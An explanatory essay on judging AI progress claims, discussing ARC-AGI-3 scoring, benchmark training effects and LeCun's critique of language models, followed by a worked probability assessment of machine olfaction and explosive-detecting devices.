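The March figure is a later correction. At the time, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the best score as 0.37 per cent.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores each level by dividing the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the machine needed and squaring the result, so these percentages are not shares of games won. A machine that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1 per cent. A score of 62.7 per cent could therefore mean finishing every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the human, or finishing 62.7 per cent of equally weighted levels as efficiently as the human and failing the rest. Squaring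 heavily penalises wasted actions, as intended, but it also makes the rise from March to September look steeper than a count of completed levels would.

Anyone who said in March that language models could never score above 50 per cent on this test was proved wrong within six months. That should make us more suspicious of the next claim that such models can never explore or plan.

A low score at release was weak evidence of a permanent limit, because the designers had looked for tasks that current models fail. Their ability to keep finding such tasks is better evidence that something is still missing. Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

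### Why a high score can mislead

A system can also do well on one of these tests while still being far from the full capability. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* describes a program with only 7 million parameters that scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, more than twice what most approaches scored before 2024. A program like this can't write a letter or book a train ticket.

Developers can also train for a test once they know its format. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, according to The Decoder, though this doesn't show that the company trained it on the actual puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, and its gain over the earlier Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with familiar mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way,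 it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. If he is right, part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice with that kind of puzzle.

Scores also depend on the testing software. ARC Prize scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8 per cent using a set-up that discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a threefold gain and this would be nearly fivefold. Chollet accepted general settings that every customer can use, but not software built for the test. That distinction is sensible, because in an earlier experiment Opus 4.6 with hand-made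 software scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

Suppose that in March 2026 a judge gives language models a 40 per cent chance of reaching some written target for human-level AI by 2035. The judge thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model will score above 60 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 by September if language models will reach the target, and a 10 per cent chance if they won't. If a model does get that score by September, the odds of reaching the target triple from 2:3 to 2:1, so the judge's estimate rises to 67 per cent.

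Suppose the judge had remembered that developers can train for the test. A high score would then be more likely either way, say 0.6 if the models will reach the target and 0.4 if they won't. The same result would multiply the odds by only 1.5, raising the estimate to 50 per cent. Similar scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shouldn't each count in full, because a model that is good at one kind of abstract puzzle will often be good at others.

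### LeCun's claim about language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026. He thinks a different route will work. The ARC-AGI scores can't directly refute him, because he never said language models would fail at puzzles.

One of LeCun's arguments is easier to test. In 2023 he pointed out that a language model writes one piece of text at a time. If each piece has a chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* pieces is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. If *e* is 1 in 10,000, an answer of 10,000 pieces has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and an answer of 100,000 pieces has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

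The arithmetic is correct, but the argument has not held up well because it assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. A model can recover by running its own program and fixing the fault when it crashes. Models can now complete programming tasks that take skilled people many hours, so either their fatal errors are extremely rare or they correct many of their mistakes.

LeCun's other main argument, which is stronger, is that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that an intelligent system has to learn how the world behaves before it can plan in it. He favours systems that learn from video and predict what will happen next in an abstract form, rather than predicting every pixel. The small games on a coloured grid in ARC-AGI-3 are a poor test of this argument, so even a perfect score would leave most of it unrefuted.

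Both sides also need to agree, before the result arrives, on what counts as a language model. Developers now train their models with rewards as well as text and let them use images and other software. If such a system learned to run a kitchen, LeCun's supporters could say that the additions made this possible, while his opponents could say that it was still a language model.

### What each side should expect next

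LeCun has made at least one prediction with a deadline. At Davos in January 2025 he said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use current language models as the central part of an AI system. The blogger Alberto was more optimistic. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, in July 2026, he suggested, half in jest, that ARC-AGI-3 would be solved by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued. In September GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score with software that preserved its reasoning, but it scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up, so his forecast is still open for that set-up.

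In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported those two results and added that OpenAI had published no score for Astra on GDPval, its test of tasks from real occupations. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so a GDPval score would be a better measure of progress toward that goal than another puzzle score.

The two views lead to different expectations about several things that people can measure.

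| What to measure | If language models will reach human level | If LeCun is right |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of puzzle, kept secret until the test | Scores soon approach those on familiar kinds | Scores drop sharply whenever the format changes |
| Real jobs lasting months, without supervision | Models complete longer and longer jobs | Progress stalls well short of a whole job, even with much more computing power |
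| Physical work in an unfamiliar home | Models manage it after some training on video and robot data | They keep failing at things a child learns easily |
| Systems that learn mainly from video | They remain behind, or end up as parts of language models | They overtake language models while using much less data |

A fair judge should give most weight to the long jobs, because an employer's real work is hard to train for in advance and covers much more of the capability in question than any puzzle does. If a language model did an ordinary office job for six months as well as the person it replaced, LeCun's claim would be much less likely to be true, at least for work that doesn't involve handling physical objects. If several companies increased their computing power tenfold and their models still failed after a few days of work, the judge should consider his claim much more likely. A failure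 by one company would count for less, since the fault might lie in its product.

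## A complete assessment worked through on machine smell

Machine smell is a useful case for the whole procedure because biologists understand some stages of smell well and others hardly at all. People have about 400 kinds of working odorant receptor, according to *Decoding Smell from Receptor Structure*. These are proteins in the nose that respond to airborne molecules. Linda Buck and Richard Axel discovered the genes for them in 1991, and *A comparative study of machine learning models on molecular fingerprints* credits the discovery with revealing a combinatorial code. One molecule activates several kinds of receptor and one kind responds to many molecules, so the brain has to identify a smell from the whole pattern of active receptors.

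Scientists still disagree about which property of a molecule a receptor detects. In shape theories, the molecule has to fit a pocket in the receptor. In vibration theories, the receptor responds to the frequencies at which the molecule's atoms vibrate. The two mirror-image forms of carvone vibrate identically, yet one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, which a simple vibration theory can't easily explain. Zanineli, Lopes and colleagues (2026) describe the debate as ongoing in *Heterogeneous Molecular Signatures of Human Odor Perception*. They trained models on electronic, vibrational and structural properties of molecules, and found that no single kind of property best predicted every odour.

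The first structure of a human odorant receptor, OR51E2, dates only to 2023, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Later that year, *Understanding the molecular mechanisms of odorant binding and activation* compared a composite receptor of the OR52 family with and without its odorant and showed which parts move. Researchers have structures for only a handful of the 400 kinds of receptor, and even a complete set would leave the later stages in the brain unexplained. In *High-precision mapping reveals the structure of odor coding in the human brain*, Sagar, Shanahan and colleagues (2023) recorded brain responses to 160 odours because it was unclear how patterns of activity in the cortex correspond to what people say they smell.

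### Two targets

"Can a machine smell?" is too vague to assess, so here are two written targets.

| | Describing a molecule | Finding a trace substance |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Given only a molecule's structure, rate how well each of 55 odour words applies | Find a named explosive hidden in luggage |
| Level | Closer to a trained panel's average than the median panellist is, for at least half the molecules | At least as many finds as trained dogs, with no more false alarms |
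| Conditions | 300 new molecules, chosen and smelled by a laboratory with no stake in the model | A blind trial beside dogs for six months in a working airport, with no more upkeep than the dogs get |
| Resources | Any computer | A portable device that contains no whole animal and costs no more to run than a dog team |
| Date | End of 2030 | End of 2030 |

A trained dog is an existence proof for most of the second target. It shows that enough molecules can escape from a bag for something portable to detect them in a busy building, though not that people can build such a thing. The selection effect matters as little here as it did for echolocation. Insects also have a sense of smell that evolved separately from ours. *The structural basis of odorant recognition in insect olfactory receptors* (Del Mármol, Yedlin and Ruta, 2021) found that one insect receptor is a channel that opens when an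 odorant binds to it. Our receptors instead start a chain of reactions inside the cell, so nature has at least two mechanisms for detecting odours.

The first target, telling how a substance smells from a drawing of its molecule, has no natural example, because panellists and animals smell the substance itself. Human smell shows only that molecules produce fairly consistent smells, so there is a relationship between structure and smell to look for. Chemists had reason to doubt that this relationship would be simple. *Hierarchies of smell* gives some examples in which adding one methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) leaves a smell unchanged, and others in which it removes the smell completely.

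"As reliable as a trained dog" also has to be tied to a particular job. Digital Trends' *AI's new cancer-screening partner has four legs and a very good nose* reports a study by the Indian company Dognosis, in which seven dogs sniffed masks that 1,502 people had breathed into. With software interpreting the dogs' behaviour, they correctly classified more than 90 per cent of the 283 people with cancer and more than 91 per cent of the 1,219 without it, which could still mean around 100 false alarms. That rate is tolerable in a screening test if doctors follow up the alarms, but an airport checking 20,000 bags a day would get as many as 1,800 false alarms. Independent oncologists quoted in The Straits Times' *Can dogs sniff out cancer with the help of AI?* want larger trials before drawing conclusions.

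### Learning the smell of molecules

The four main routes are learning from labelled molecules, using biological receptors, mass spectrometry and arrays of artificial sensors. Mass spectrometry and artificial sensors can't meet the first target because the machine gets no sample. Learning from labelled molecules is the main candidate.

*A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception* (Lee, Mayhew and colleagues, 2023) is the landmark result. It describes a graph neural network trained on about 5,000 molecules that two fragrance databases had labelled with words such as "creamy" and "grassy". The network treats a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. Each atom starts with a list of numbers, such as its atomic number and how many hydrogens it carries. In each round, the network updates every atom's list using its neighbours' lists, so the numbers come to reflect more of the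 surrounding structure. It then combines the lists into 256 numbers, the molecule's position on the "principal odor map", and uses these to calculate a score for each odour word.

Lee and colleagues tested the model on 400 molecules that differed in structure or smell from anything in the training data. At least 15 trained people smelled each one twice and rated it on 55 words. The researchers dropped 77 molecules, mostly because the smell was too weak or the sample was known or suspected to be contaminated. For 53 per cent of the remaining 323, the model's description was closer to the panel's average than the median panellist's was. For an older method trained on the same data, the figure was 41 per cent.

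A result of 53 per cent, or about 171 of 323 molecules, is best read as a draw. The standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, so a model exactly as good as the median panellist would often do that well by luck. Lee and colleagues call the model "roughly on par". The result is still remarkable, because the panellists could smell the samples and the model had only the molecules' structures.

Some of the panel's answers were wrong because the samples were contaminated. Lee and colleagues checked 50 samples to find out which chemical people were smelling. The odour came from a contaminant in 15 of them and from the named molecule alone in only 11. The sample of one supposedly new molecule smelled buttery because it contained diacetyl, a well-known butter flavouring. The researchers had chosen many of the 50 because the model and panel disagreed, so contamination was probably less common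 in the full set. They still estimated that nearly a third of their samples were significantly contaminated.

While the paper was under review, three of its authors joined Osmo, a company that sells some of the technology, and they own shares in it. They have not released the training code or about 45 per cent of the test structures. The written target requires an outside laboratory for these reasons, though they don't make the result wrong.

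Progress on the standard database has since been slow. In *A General-Purpose Molecular Foundation Model Transfers Across Diverse Olfactory Tasks*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a network already trained on the three-dimensional shapes of many molecules and trained it further on the same fragrance data. Given one molecule that has a certain label and one that doesn't, it ranks the right one higher 89.9 per cent of the time, against 89.4 per cent for the model of Lee and colleagues, and the margins of error overlap. Such scores also overstate performance when most labels are rare. Averaged over all the labels, only about 43 per cent of the new model's positive predictions were correct.

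Predicting how mirror-image molecules differ in smell is still a weakness. A model that reads a flat diagram gives both forms the same description. The new model can tell them apart, but for the 34 labels on which the two forms differ, it was right about which form had the label only 19 times, when guessing would get 17. A model this poor at mirror images could still meet the first target, because such pairs would be a small part of a typical set of 300 molecules.

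The newest claims come from Osmo itself. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that the company had collected more than 10 million human ratings of smells and says its model recognises and distinguishes smells about as well as an average person. According to *ИИ получил ещё одно необычное «чувство» — обоняние* (2026), earlier databases had fewer than 200,000 human descriptions. If a shortage of data caused the slow progress, fifty times as much should help a lot. But an average person is an easier standard than a trained panellist, and the company's claim that its model beat the staff perfumers of a large firm has no independent confirmation. The smell researcher Avery Gilbert has criticised some of Osmo's claims as not transparent enough.

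### Detecting something in the air

Everyday smells are mixtures, and knowing how each ingredient smells isn't enough to predict how the mixture will smell. In *Predicting Odor Perceptual Similarity from Odor Structure*, Snitz, Yablonka and colleagues (2013) asked 139 people to compare 64 mixtures of 4 to 43 ingredients. A model that treated each mixture as a single combined list of properties predicted the ratings much better than one that considered the ingredients separately. In 2026 Han and colleagues pooled four sets of mixture data, and their best predictions correlated at 0.58 with people's judgements, accounting for about a third of the variation. The learning method may not be the main problem, since *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026) reports that simpler methods do about as well as deep networks on this task.

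An airport detector only has to find one substance in a mixture, not describe the whole mixture. One way to do this is to use real receptors, which copies the part of the nose that detects odours without anyone having to explain how the brain interprets the signals. This is difficult in practice because human odorant receptors rarely reach the surface of the cells in which laboratories try to produce them. Whole antennae work better. In 2020 Baranidharan Raman's group at Washington University in St. Louis distinguished explosive vapours with about 80 per cent accuracy by pooling recordings from the brains of seven locusts. The experiment shows that engineers can read a useful signal from a biological nose, although the written target excludes the device because it contains whole animals.

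A mass spectrometer gives molecules an electric charge, breaks many of them into fragments and sorts the pieces by mass. The resulting pattern helps to identify the substance and also contains information about its smell. *Overview of AI-Based Scent Creation* describes a neural network that learned to predict odour words from the mass spectra of 180 essential oils, and a program that worked backwards from the words to a recipe. To find explosives, a spectrometer only has to identify the substance. The difficulties are collecting enough of it from the air and fitting a vacuum pump into a portable device. Airports already use a related instrument, the ion mobility spectrometer, to check swabs wiped over bags. But staff have to choose and wipe each bag, whereas a dog can sniff for explosives as it walks along a queue.

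Arrays of artificial sensors are cheaper and lighter. Each sensor responds to many gases, and software learns to recognise the combined pattern. The Brighter Side of News' *Berkeley's new electronic nose recognizes food odors and signs of spoilage* describes an array of 16 sensors that told 16 foods and stages of freshness apart with 92.6 per cent accuracy and also detected 0.05 grams of walnut. This is a good result, since guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time, but every sample belonged to one of the 16 categories. In an airport, nearly every smell would be new to the device, and it would have to avoid raising an alarm for any of them.

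Results also get worse outside the laboratory. *Smell with Genji* (2026) mentions a large dataset of everyday substances on which accuracy fell markedly when the system had to sample live air instead of using recorded signals. Sensors change as they age and get dirty, which engineers call *drift*. *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026) says that even slight drift can spoil the patterns the software has learned. Humidity and temperature affect the readings too.

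The number of scent receptors in an animal's nose is a poor guide to how many sensors a machine would need. The Straits Times reports that dogs have about 300 million and people about five million. These must be counts of cells, and most of those cells are duplicates of several hundred kinds. Duplicates make a faint signal easier to distinguish from noise, but an engineer can also do that by drawing in more air or measuring for longer.

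### Limits and shared obstacles

No known limit rules out either target. Neither a device nor a dog can detect a substance if none of its molecules escape the bag.

The first target has a different kind of limit, because the panel's average ratings in the two sessions had a correlation of only 0.80. If the errors in the two sessions were independent, we would expect even a perfect model to reach a correlation of only about √0.80, or 0.89, with one session's ratings. This rules out perfect agreement but not the target, since the same noise affects the panellists.

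Obstacles that several approaches share matter more. Any model that describes smells in words needs people to label them, which is slow. *Machine learning for smell* (Fichtelmann and Westermayr, 2025) had to combine two sources to get odour-strength data for about 2,000 molecules. For the airport detector, drift and humidity mainly affect sensor arrays and living receptors. An operator can check a spectrometer more easily by testing it on a known substance and seeing whether the masses are correct. All three detectors share the problem of recognising the explosive among perfumes, food, fuel and cleaning products that change from day to day.

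### Putting numbers on the two targets

The probabilities that follow are the author's own, chosen to illustrate the method.

For describing molecules, the author gives the learning route a 0.85 chance of producing a passing model by the end of 2030. The 2023 model matched the median panellist on a similar test, and developers now have far more data. A new model might still fail, mainly because an outside laboratory could choose harder molecules or clean its samples better. The author gives working from receptor structures a 0.05 chance, which raises the combined chance only to 0.86.

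The probability depends more on how this target is worded than on any of the evidence. Suppose the model also had to match the median panellist on 100 everyday mixtures. The author would give a model that passes the original test only a 0.4 chance of passing this one too, so the overall probability would fall to about 0.34.

For the airport detector, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that by the end of 2030 somebody can reliably recognise a substance against an unfamiliar background. If so, the author gives mass spectrometry a 0.4 chance of meeting the rest of the target, sensor arrays 0.15 and biological receptors 0.1. With the formula for combining routes, the total is:

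0.3 × [1 − (0.6 × 0.85 × 0.9)] = 0.3 × 0.541 = 0.16

Changing one input at a time shows which of these guesses matters most.

| Input | Range tried | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody solves the background problem | 0.1 to 0.6 | 5% to 32% |
| Mass spectrometry works, given that | 0.1 to 0.7 | 9% to 23% |
| Sensor arrays work, given that | 0.05 to 0.4 | 15% to 20% |
| Biological receptors work, given that | 0.02 to 0.3 | 15% to 19% |

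An assessor with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the background problem, for example by asking the makers of each kind of detector for results from busy buildings. Improving the estimate for biological receptors would hardly change the assessment.

Adding 0.02 for unnamed routes brings the total to 0.18, which looks high given the field's record. Krishna Persaud and George Dodd described an electronic nose in 1982, and about 44 years later no device has met a target like this one. With a first-year chance of 1/50, Davidson's formula gives only a 4 per cent chance of success from 2027 to 2030. Raising that to 18 per cent would require evidence about five times as likely if success is near as if it isn't. Laboratory results that get worse in live air are not that strong. *AI-powered fragrance company Osmo raises $70 million in Series B funding* (Jensen, 2026) reports that even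 Osmo's chief executive, Alex Wiltschko, who has every reason to be optimistic, describes a tool that could do the work of medical service dogs as the company's "Mount Everest". The author would lower the estimate to about 10 per cent.

That estimate should rise sharply if a detector of any kind worked for six months in a real terminal without extra maintenance, but another high score on a fixed list of foods should barely change it.

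### If the theory had to come first

In 2015, someone who wanted the dispute between shape and vibration settled before judging machine smell would have given the first target very little chance. Eight years later, a model performed as well as trained panellists, although it had learned nothing about receptors and the dispute was still open. The same map also helps predict how other animals respond to odours. *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* tested it on 16 datasets from nine species, including mosquitoes and mice, where it outperformed general-purpose chemical descriptions.

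The same person might have made the opposite mistake about the second target, by expecting machines to replace dogs soon after biologists explained how the nose works. A complete theory of receptors wouldn't stop a sensor from ageing or remove the perfume from the air in an airport. It would probably help most with the cases that models still get wrong, such as musks, which smell alike despite belonging to at least five structural families, and mirror-image molecules.

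Waiting for the theory would also have drawn attention away from the samples. Lee and colleagues cite a 2017 paper on tests of the vibration theory, which found that tiny impurities contribute significantly to the results of receptor studies. Researchers needed purer samples both to settle the theory and to build the machine.
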